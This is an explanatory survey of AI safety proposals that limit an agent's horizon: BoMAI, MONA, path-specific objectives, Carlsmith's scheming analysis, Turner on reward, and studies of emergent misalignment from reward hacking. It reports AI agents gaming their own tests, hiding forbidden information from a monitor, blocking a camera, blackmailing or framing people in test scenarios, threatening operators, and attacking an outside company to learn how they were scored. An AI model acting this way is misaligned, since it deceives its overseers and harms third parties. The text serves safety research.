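Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail more serious than ordinary deception. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it full reward. They answer that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator discards everything the agent has said, including any useful work from the episode.

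One forum commenter thought the design was safe because the agent could manipulate the operator. If fooling the operator is the easiest way to get full reward, the agent will never attempt anything harder, such as breaking out of the box. Making the operator harder to fool would then make escape more attractive. Cohen disagreed, and said the design was safe because the agent had no goals outside the box, which required the box to be secure. On his account, a better operator makes the answers more useful without making them more dangerous, but any weakness in the box becomes more important.

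### Which tasks fit in one episode

The operator has to judge the work before leaving, so the task could be to write a persuasive essay or a mathematical proof, but not to run a drug trial. Wei Dai gave an example of how this setup can distort answers. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, saying so would make the operator leave and the agent would get no more reward, so it answers no. If the operator instead entered a single reward for the whole episode, and entering it ended the episode, the agent would no longer have this incentive to keep them in the room.

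Longer projects would have to be divided into episodes. In Cohen's example, a cancer researcher asks for a research proposal, goes out to test it, and returns having learned something even if the proposal fails. In another episode, the researcher could ask for the best argument against a proposal. The agent wouldn't defend its earlier answer, since it no longer cares about that episode. Wei Dai objected that the counterargument would also be optimised to sound good, so the researcher would need an argument against that too, and the number of possible exchanges would grow exponentially.

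Putting two agents in the room might help. This variant builds on AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human picks the winner. Outside a sealed room, either debater might seek power to settle the result in its favour. Cohen and colleagues propose that both lose if the door opens early. False arguments may fail more often when a capable opponent attacks them.

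Manipulation remains a problem. Cohen suggested that if one debater warned that the other was about to take control of the judge's mind, the judge could stop reading the accused debater and give the accuser a 25% chance of winning. Wei Dai noted that a debater who really was trying to manipulate the judge would still win 75% of the time after being caught. Cohen concluded that debate works only if manipulation is easier to expose than to carry out. Neither of them knew how to test this without a very capable AI.

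The other variant rewards the agent for improving the operator's predictions. After reading the agent's text, the operator assigns a probability c to some event. The agent's score is log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it doesn't. The result may arrive long after the episode, so the agent uses its predictions of a record of outcomes. In the agent's models, this record doesn't depend on its actions, so it has no reason to rig the events. The operator could then ask about the distant future, but would still have to understand the answers.

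### Could it compete with ordinary training?

BoMAI can't be built as described because, as one commenter noted, its planning method compares a number of action sequences that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The commenter also doubted that the result would be smarter than an equally large group of people. Cohen answered that a practical version would use a more efficient search, and that designers would then have to check whether the change made the agent unsafe. He saw no low limit on its abilities, since it is an ordinary reinforcement learner apart from its unusual prior.

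Christiano thought the larger handicap was that people would get answers that looked good instead of good answers. Anyone who relied on BoMAI would quickly fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. The variants might reduce this disadvantage, but they wouldn't let the agent test its ideas outside the room, use the internet or manage a project for a month. Ordinary training can reward a system for all of these things.

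Another commenter expected the system's owners to remove the safety measures for this reason and run the agent continuously in the real world. Cohen replied that people who believed the measures prevented human extinction would keep them, and that his algorithm didn't add to the existing pressure to build dangerous systems. But that existing pressure could still lead owners to remove the measures. Owners would most like to remove the sealed room. Keeping only the short horizon would bring the agent closer to how developers train language models, but it would lose the causal argument on which the theorem depends.

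## Training on one step at a time with human approval

BoMAI counts reward over a whole episode, so its room has to stay sealed until the episode ends. A designer could shorten the horizon to a single step, leaving the agent no time to arrange anything before its reward arrives. But most useful tasks take many steps, and an agent that counts only the current step's reward has no reason to prepare for later steps, so someone else has to plan ahead.

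Paul Christiano proposed an *approval-directed agent*, which estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would make the move its overseer thinks best, and would pass over a winning move if the overseer didn't see its merit. The overseer can rate an action highly because of what it leads to, so the agent can carry out a long plan one step at a time without valuing the plan's result.

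### How MONA changes the training signal

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and tested it. The method targets *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. A hack is *multi-step* if it needs at least two steps that wouldn't earn the reward separately, such as covering a camera and then doing something the camera would have caught.

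Suppose an agent in state sᵢ is considering action a. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) × r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over j = i + 1, …, T

where r is the reward for one step, T is the last step of the episode, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. An early action gets credit for every later reward it makes possible, even if nobody understands how it did so. MONA trains the agent to maximise

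r_I(sᵢ, a) + r_A(sᵢ, a)

This formula has no sum over later steps. The first term is the immediate reward for the action. The second is *approval*, the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward is often zero in the middle of a task, because the agent hasn't achieved anything yet. At those steps, the agent learns only from approval.

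Ordinary reinforcement learning can also add an overseer's forecasts to the reward for each step. But unlike MONA, it still credits earlier actions for later rewards, so the agent learns to set up those rewards as well as to satisfy the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a result about this difference, using the same kind of causal diagram as the argument for BoMAI. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it counts. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward in the episode, while under MONA they run only through the state the action immediately affects and the two rewards for that action. The agent still has a reason to make the overseer think well of its current action, but no reason to prepare a trick that would earn reward later.

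### An agent that writes its own tests

The experiments compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same feedback. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash works on a programming problem in two steps. It first writes ten tests that a correct program should pass, then the program itself. Another copy of the model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how well they cover the problem. The program's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test score has a tenth of the weight of this reward.

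In a made-up example, thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1 for correctness, and the agent's program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. If we ignore the penalty for length, ordinary training gives thorough tests a reward of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and trivial ones 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so it favours trivial tests. MONA gives both 0.1.

Farquhar and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times on a set of 649 problems. They kept another 500 for evaluation, and measured real performance with high-quality tests that the agents hadn't written. The ordinary agents earned more reward in training than the MONA agents but did worse on these tests. When asked to sort a list, the MONA agent did so. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent instead wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, along with ten copies of a test whose list was already in order. Leaving out the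 sorting command saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to its reward.

MONA didn't reward the agent for thorough tests, as the tie in the example shows. The variety in its tests probably came from the model's earlier training, and MONA gave it no incentive to abandon that variety. The result therefore shows that removing later rewards can preserve good habits, but it is weaker evidence about whether approval can teach new ones. The set-up was also somewhat artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers made room for training to improve it by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions.

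### Nationality hidden in a loan summary

In another experiment, the same model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

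Across five training runs for each method, the ordinary agents scored close to 1 and the MONA agents about 0.4. The monitor's penalties were negligible for both. To find out how the ordinary agents scored so high, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

The ordinary agents had hidden the nationality in the tone of their summaries. One application was for a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the agents treated her finances as sound. When she was listed as English, they warned that she had very little money left over and that this needed careful consideration.

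It's less clear that the agents learned this to evade the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The researchers also tested whether the trick depended on the agent's two steps working together. They gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and had the copy make the decisions. Early in training, the ordinary agent's summaries worked almost as well on the copy as on the agent itself, so the agent was mostly exploiting how any reader would react to a gloomy summary. Later, the agent became better than the copy at recovering the nationality, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its two steps.

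In a fourth experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes signalling their limits through the size of their opening bids, but always went back to competing. They also competed under MONA, so the experiment gave no useful comparison between the two methods.

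### Blocking the camera

The language-model tasks have only two steps, so the researchers used a simple grid world to study longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four grid has up to 50 moves to push boxes into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. In a simple form of sensor tampering, the agent can first block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

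The researchers varied the horizon in this environment, training agents to add up immediate rewards over a set number of steps and rely on approval for everything after that. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more moves, the agent learned to do it only at longer horizons. A designer won't usually know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so this result is only a rough guide to choosing a horizon.

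In a version that trained neural networks, the ordinary agent hacked its reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. For MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took these percentages from the released data. MONA also corrected an agent that started out blocking the camera every time, which took about as long as training a new agent.

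These results depend on an unusually good overseer. Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best way to do the task as intended and calculated the approval for each move from that solution. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, though, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to do anything useful, but it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval.

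### What the overseer may look at

Approval has to come from a forecast, because information about what actually happened can bring the hacking back. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary, then used the result as approval for the summary. The agent quickly learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the profitable answer. The agent was still optimizing the reward for only one step, but that reward now depended on what followed.

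In the safest kind of approval they describe, the overseer imagines finishing the task themselves and judges whether the agent's action would help. This restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out alone. In a looser kind, the overseer judges how useful the action seems if the agent carries on, so the agent can use plans that a person can recognise as good but couldn't have devised.

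The overseer can also spend a long time on a forecast, commission research or open a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. But traders in a market on the loan task might notice the hidden nationality, predict a high reward and bid up the approval without anyone intending it. At the extreme, the overseer watches the whole episode and rewards each action for its actual results, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

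This method does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, some agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer for each test, until the penalty for long code outweighed the benefit. Another example is a chatbot flattering a user in a single reply. In a post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that such hacks are easier to notice and usually less harmful than multi-step ones, because designers can make each step small. For a very capable agent, though, steps might have to be very small to be safe.

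### What a short horizon costs

MONA will almost always earn less of the training reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the total. Whether this matters depends on what behaviour the extra reward was for. In the loan task, MONA's decisions were correct about 70% of the time instead of almost always, but the designers wanted to give up that extra accuracy. In the programming task, MONA's agents wrote better programs despite earning less reward.

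These comparisons favour MONA because the researchers built each task so that most of the extra reward came from cheating. MONA would most clearly reduce real performance in a task where good plans look strange. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated that move poorly in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty producing it.

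In theory, the loss could be small. Suppose approval exactly equals the future reward an expert could expect to earn after the action. MONA then picks the step that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. By a standard theorem in reinforcement learning, an agent that does this at every step does at least as well as the expert, and perfectly if the expert is perfect. But the result requires exact forecasts for every situation the agent might reach, including ones the expert has never seen.

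The size of the loss on ordinary tasks is still unknown. One reader of the post by Farquhar and colleagues asked for tests on tasks not chosen for their opportunities to cheat. A team member replied that they had tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models, and that most of the team had since moved on to other projects.

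In January 2025, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for existing systems. They thought serious reward hacking was still rare and that developers could usually notice it and correct the reward. They expected noticing and correcting it to become harder with more capable systems. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers penalise whatever the scanner catches, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would give the agent no incentive to learn this unless compressing the code looked useful to the overseer.

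### Can an overseer judge a step in advance?

The main objection to MONA is that an overseer has to predict how valuable a step will be long before anyone can check. In the discussion under the post, one commenter imagined training an agent to use a computer, with AI judges rating each action without seeing its result. The agent might learn actions that the judges rate highly but that accomplish nothing.

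Rohin Shah, who also worked on the paper, answered with the example of booking a table at a restaurant. A careless overseer might approve of clicking on the menu when the agent should be booking the table. But the overseer sees the history, so they would next approve going back, and then clicking on the booking link. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which he thought would be safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

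This reply works best when progress is visible within a few steps. It helps less with a research project whose early choices show results only after months, because the overseer can't notice a bad choice in time to approve of reversing it. The overseer would have to rely on experience of similar projects. If a trick made those projects look successful, the overseer might approve of the same steps again. Information about outcomes would then reach the reward through the overseer's memory.

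Other AI systems could help with the forecasts. Arbital's *In defense of maximization* suggests that an overseer could use them to look for the strongest objections to a proposed action, or could judge an argument between two agents that propose different actions. A commenter under the MONA post outlined how such a debate could work for a model that reasons at length. Two debaters would argue about which next step was better, a person would decide, and a model trained on those decisions would supply the approval. The person would mark down any leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one. The commenter admitted that the person might eventually become too confused to judge, but thought it would be easier to fool someone about the result of a week's work than about a single step.

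Another reader asked why the overseer shouldn't just choose the actions. A member of the team pointed out that MONA's agents had improved during training, even in the loan task, where the agent started as the same model as the monitor. Judging a step can be easier than coming up with one, so an overseer may recognise a good step that it wouldn't have thought of. But the evidence for this is limited, because part of the feedback in both language-model tasks came from checking the agent's final answer rather than from a forecast.

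The RLHS research on advice that people later regret instead recommends showing raters simulated consequences. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this kind of hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible, and prefer to address flattering advice by improving raters' judgement. The choice depends on which problem is worse in a given system. Hindsight may be worth the risk for a chatbot that can do little besides give advice, but an agent that can influence what raters later see could exploit it.

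### Replacing the perfect overseer

Heath, an independent researcher, tested an imperfect overseer in the camera task. He trained two simple statistical models on examples of the task, one to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to hacking. The approval for a move was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

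As Heath himself points out, this isn't good evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that usually fails at everything has little opportunity to cheat. He trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agents might have become competent or learned to cheat.

He also reran the simplest version of the camera task, but took the figures for the neural networks from the original release. The language-model experiments are harder for outsiders to repeat because some details of Farquhar and colleagues' training procedure are proprietary. Even a successful repetition would not settle whether a trained model's objectives end up limited to the current step.

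### Removing only some incentives

MONA removes every incentive that runs through later steps, including harmless ones. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) earlier proposed a more selective method, which lets an agent plan ahead but removes its reason to influence one chosen part of the world.

They call this part the *delicate state*. It is something that designers can't easily write a reward for and that an agent could damage by influencing it on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. If Z(a) is how the delicate state would develop after action a, an ordinary agent maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)). The proposed agent maximises the expected value of

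U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is some default action. The agent evaluates each action as if the delicate state would develop the way it would have under the default, so it gains nothing by changing that state.

In a small example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates this plan as if the person were still on the path, where the short path earns nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, though, the agent takes the short path. It also has no reason to pull the person out, because the designers made it indifferent to the person's position.

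A larger test simulated an article recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users grew more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten training steps, the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst. A recommender could therefore do well by making its users' tastes more predictable, as well as by serving their existing tastes.

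Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate and their loyalty to the service as fair to influence. They tested three versions of the recommender, scored as if tastes had stayed fixed, had developed under random recommendations, or had drifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic. Over 100 runs, all three changed tastes less than a recommender with ordinary scoring, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The random-recommendation version did slightly better than the other two.

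Tastes still changed, because in this simulation people come to like what they see. Even random recommendations changed tastes, and accurate ones changed them faster. The method removes the agent's incentive to influence the delicate state, but the agent can still influence it by accident. The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence does little harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability* and acknowledge is hard to prove. If the articles that interest someone most also happen to radicalise them, a recommender could do serious damage just by predicting their interests well.

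The calculation also requires a causal model of how the agent's actions affect the delicate state and everything else. Beyond a single step, designers generally can't learn from experiments what would have happened if an action had affected one part of the world but not another, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. They also need to observe the delicate state, which is difficult for beliefs and tastes, and to decide which parts of the world count as delicate. Someone worried about people becoming too attached to a recommendation service would include their loyalty to the service as well as their tastes.

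## Whether trained models keep to the scope of their training

MONA and path-specific objectives both change which consequences count toward an agent's reward. For a planner such as BoMAI, the reward determines the agent's goal, because its designers specify the quantity it maximises. Developers of language models have less control, because they can't write a goal directly into the model and instead adjust billions of numerical parameters until it behaves well.

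In a common kind of reinforcement learning, the model takes an action a after a history h and receives a reward R. The training program then changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | h)

where π(a | h) is the probability the model gave to that action, ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise that probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The reward determines only how far the parameters move. A well-rewarded action becomes more likely in similar situations, and so does whatever processing inside the model led to it.

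The learning thermostat earns points for good readings in day-long episodes. One network trained to run it might aim for good readings today, another for a warm house today, and a third for a warm house forever. If nothing they do today affects tomorrow, all three run the boiler at the same times and earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one the developers get.

### Which episode does training enforce?

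In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls *scheming*. A system has a reason to scheme only if it has an aim that extends beyond the episode, so he first asks what an episode is.

Designers usually pick a natural unit as the training episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, which Carlsmith calls the *intuitive episode*. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action during which its consequences can affect how training changes the model. If training lasts from January to July, this period can't exceed six months, but it may be much longer than one conversation.

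He illustrates the difference with a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues. Each day, an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If training really treats each day as a separate episode, the agent should learn to take the 1. Simple agents trained with the kind of update described above did so. But some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, gave the reward away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was set to ignore later days. One way this can happen is that an agent that usually gives also usually receives, so its records link giving with high reward.

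A designer who wants a short horizon therefore has to check how the training method treats later consequences, because setting the horizon to one day in the program may not be enough.

### How an aim could outlast the episode

Even if training enforces exactly the episode the designer intended, the model may learn an aim that extends beyond it. Carlsmith describes a model trained to collect gold coins that comes to value gold coins at any time. At first, it doesn't know that other episodes exist, so the wider aim produces the same behaviour as the intended one. Once it gains *situational awareness*, meaning it understands that it is in training and how training works, it may conclude that it will get the most coins by scoring well during training, so that nobody changes its aim, and collecting coins freely afterwards.

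A long-term aim could also form after the model understands training. For example, an AI scientist's interests might keep shifting until it wanted to understand as much of the universe as possible, and it might only then realise that scoring well in training would serve this aim.

In both cases, the long-term aim arises for some other reason and leads to scheming. Carlsmith also considers whether training could extend an aim's time horizon because scheming earns reward. Suppose a model is curious only about what it can learn in the current episode, and this sometimes distracts it from its work. If its curiosity extended over many years, it would have a reason to work as well as possible now and investigate later, which would raise its reward.

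Training would have to give a model long-term goals through tiny changes, each of which improved its performance. Making the model's curiosity slightly more long-term might not change its behaviour at all. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to the connections in his brain seems likely to make him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule the process out, because people have poor intuitions about what many small changes can achieve when there are so many possible directions.

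Carlsmith's main reason for expecting long-term aims is that aims don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn the aim of solving it, and that aim needn't expire after five minutes. A model may also measure time in its own units. If it learns to finish a task within 100 clicks, those clicks could take a minute in training and a week in an office. It might also start with a mix of habits and desires and later organise them into a single aim with no time limit. Some people have adopted very long-term goals after thinking about ethics, but Carlsmith gives the comparison between these people and models little weight because other thoughtful people still focus on the near future.

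On the other hand, training never directly rewards concern for what happens after the episode, and it penalises that concern whenever it reduces performance within the episode. A model given five minutes to solve a problem would receive no reward if it spent them writing an appeal for someone to solve it within the next century.

Developers can also test for long-term aims. In a hypothetical test, a model chooses between five coins now, or one coin now and 20 after the episode ends. A model that wants coins at any time takes the second option and earns a reward of 1 instead of 5, so training weakens the aim behind that choice. The test may stop working once the model has situational awareness, because the model could then take the five coins to hide its aim. It would give up 16 coins, but the chance to collect coins freely after training would be worth far more.

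Short training episodes therefore remove the direct pressure toward long-term aims but don't prevent them from arising in other ways. Testing for such aims before the model understands its situation should help, although developers may not know exactly when it gains that understanding.

Carlsmith doubts an assumption behind most of this reasoning, which is that an aim is a separate part of a model that training can replace without changing the model's abilities. He imagines two equally able people who work on a factory farm. Bob is an animal-rights advocate who wants to donate his wages, and Fred loves the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects what he notices and how he handles the animals. If models are like this, it may be hard for training to turn an honest model into a schemer, and it may be just as hard for a designer to shorten a model's horizon without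 changing much else about it.

### Turner's view of reward

In Carlsmith's example, a model's goal is to get gold coins, and it pursues reward as a means of keeping that goal. The example fits Turner's 2022 argument that reward shapes a trained system, but the system won't usually come to value reward above everything else. He counts a system as valuing reward this way if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

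Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that was active at the time, such as recognising litter and reaching for the bin. The robot may later learn how the button works and consider pressing it, but its existing tendencies, which are about litter, will guide that decision. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting litter, so a robot that cares about litter has a reason to leave the button alone.

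If Turner is right, sensor tampering is less likely than the results about AIXI suggest, because AIXI is defined as maximising whatever arrives in its reward channel and a trained system is not. However, if the system happens to press the reward button during training, the reward will make it more likely to press it again. To prevent this, Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the system can understand what pressing it would do.

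The same argument makes it harder to give a system a local aim. Rewarding a thermostat for good readings equally favours aiming for anything that always accompanies them, such as a warm house or a running boiler. Turner compares this to evolution, which favoured creatures that left many descendants but produced people who mostly want other things. A causal diagram like the one for MONA shows which behaviour the reward will strengthen, but not what the trained system will value.

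Turner originally thought a system would develop other aims before it knew enough to think about reward. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably puts reward first.

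Turner also points out that people use "reward hacking" to mean both interfering with the reward signal for its own sake and finding an unintended way to pass, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program. He thinks nearly all the cases seen so far are of the second kind. But a system that pursues reward can behave the same way as one that has only learned a trick, and when a model writes about getting a high reward, the phrase may refer only to doing well.

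### Does cheating on tests spread to other behaviour?

Two studies from 2025 found that training on a narrow trick can change how a model behaves elsewhere, as Yudelson and Ivanov recount in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. In one of them, *School of Reward Hacks*, published in August, Taylor and colleagues trained models on example conversations in which an assistant exploits a flawed way of grading its work. In a typical conversation, the user requests a thank-you note and reveals that the grader will count phrases like "grateful". The models went on to exploit unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones, and some of them also became misaligned in other ways.

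Those models learned from examples, but in November MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported results from reinforcement learning on the company's own coding tasks. They first told the models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or by training them on invented documents. The models that learned to cheat then cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow task leads to broader misbehaviour like this.

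Outsiders couldn't repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic doesn't release its models or training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and programming-contest problems, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their tests of wider behaviour included two invented office scenarios. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In the other, a trading assistant will gain influence if a human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate evidence against that colleague.

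Most models learned to cheat, but the wider effects varied. The table shows how often five of the more misaligned models behaved badly.

| Model and how it learned about the tricks | General questions | Blocking the monitor | Framing the colleague | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, from its prompt | 2.1% | 1% | 18% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, from its prompt | 1.3% | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
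| Olmo 32B, from its prompt | 1.2% | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| Olmo 7B, from documents | 2.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 32B, from documents | 2.1% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |

Much of the increase came from the scenario with the colleague. Cheating on tests may have made these models more inclined to seek influence, or it may have taught them to take any obvious shortcut, including the one in this scenario. The comparison is also uncertain for the smaller Olmo model trained on documents, because a version trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed also became slightly more misaligned.

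Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so it had to cheat to pass, and they described some tricks in its prompt. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also scored worse on a combined measure of misalignment, which included office scenarios and conversations run by an automated auditor. Models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes didn't show this change.

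Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating on coding tasks hardly spread to other kinds of bad behavior. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide variety of coding tasks with loopholes, without telling the models about the loopholes. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes invented new tricks in unfamiliar settings. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But on the six tests from Anthropic's study, the trained models behaved no worse than the originals, and nearly all the scores were close to zero.

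Both models developed emergent misalignment when trained on examples of bad behaviour, so they weren't immune to it. Yudelson and Ivanov think that varied tasks may have taught the models separate tricks, whereas a model that uses the same few tricks everywhere might come to treat cheating as part of its character. Reading documents about reward hacking might also lead a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character. They acknowledge that longer or better training might have produced a different result.

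Their models also give Turner's view some support. A system with a strong general desire for reward would be expected to look for loopholes in any task with a score. These models sought reward more often than the original models did, but in unfamiliar settings they often tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped.

### What limited the spread

According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the countermeasures that worked in Anthropic's study were preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the bad behaviour doesn't spread. Jose and Stastny reproduced this result, finding that inoculated models scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

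Inoculation is also evidence that reward alone does not determine what a model learns. The inoculated and ordinary models earned the same reward for the same tricks, but they behaved differently elsewhere because their prompts presented the tricks differently. A designer who restricts only the reward therefore leaves out how the prompt presents the task, which also affects how far the training spreads.

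Jose and Stastny then tried to provide the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model adopted this opinion and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models. A model can therefore express the belief its designers wanted without that belief controlling what it learns next.

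Inoculation hasn't always worked. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, the prompt that encouraged cheating led to the highest average misalignment. When a reader asked about this, they agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) reports that common countermeasures can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. A model could then pass the usual tests and still misbehave when the trigger appears.

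Teaching a model good principles first doesn't reliably limit what it learns from later rewards. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS 20B to follow a written set of rules, including never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat despite the rules. On short written tasks it still cheated less than the original model, so some of the earlier training survived.

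In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain language. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests phrased as mathematics, up from 8%. The rate rose somewhat for requests phrased as computer code, but hardly at all for requests in plain language or ones set in a story.

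Training can therefore produce fairly narrow behaviour, at least when it includes examples on both sides of the boundary. To teach a time limit this way, developers would need cases where doing well now conflicts with doing well later, such as the choice between five coins now and 20 after the episode. They would also need the model not to recognise those cases as tests.

Khursheed and colleagues found that the model with written rules learned the harmful behaviour more slowly but caught up by the end of training. In 92% of its harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. A rule that limits an agent to its assigned task could fail in the same way if the agent learns to argue that whatever it does is part of the task.

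### Agents that left their task

These experiments measure wider misbehaviour, mostly in invented scenarios, and none directly measures how far ahead a model's aims extend. In a real incident, agents' actions reached beyond the company testing them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how they were being scored.

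Passing one's own test is a local objective, but pursuing it seems to have led agents in this case to attack a company that had no part in their task. Similarly, Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip AI had reason to take over a factory just to check its paperclip count. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task, so they didn't simply misunderstand its limits.

It's less clear what the agents wanted. An agent could have tried to find out how the scoring worked because it valued its score, because it wanted to complete its task, or because it had learned to look for loopholes. Some agents also risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own result. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning, but had to rely on often unreliable AI systems for much of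 the analysis. Even a complete record might not settle the question, because agents with different aims can give the same reasons for the same action.

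## Valuing only the next day and delegating the longer term

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shortens the period that a person has to judge, whereas BoMAI and MONA shorten the period that an AI's reward covers. The person compares possible versions of the next 24 hours and chooses whom to trust with later decisions. The AI then uses a long chain of such choices to work out what to do about the distant future. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems serve human interests, and they offer the idea as a rough sketch.

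### Asking an AI what it already knows

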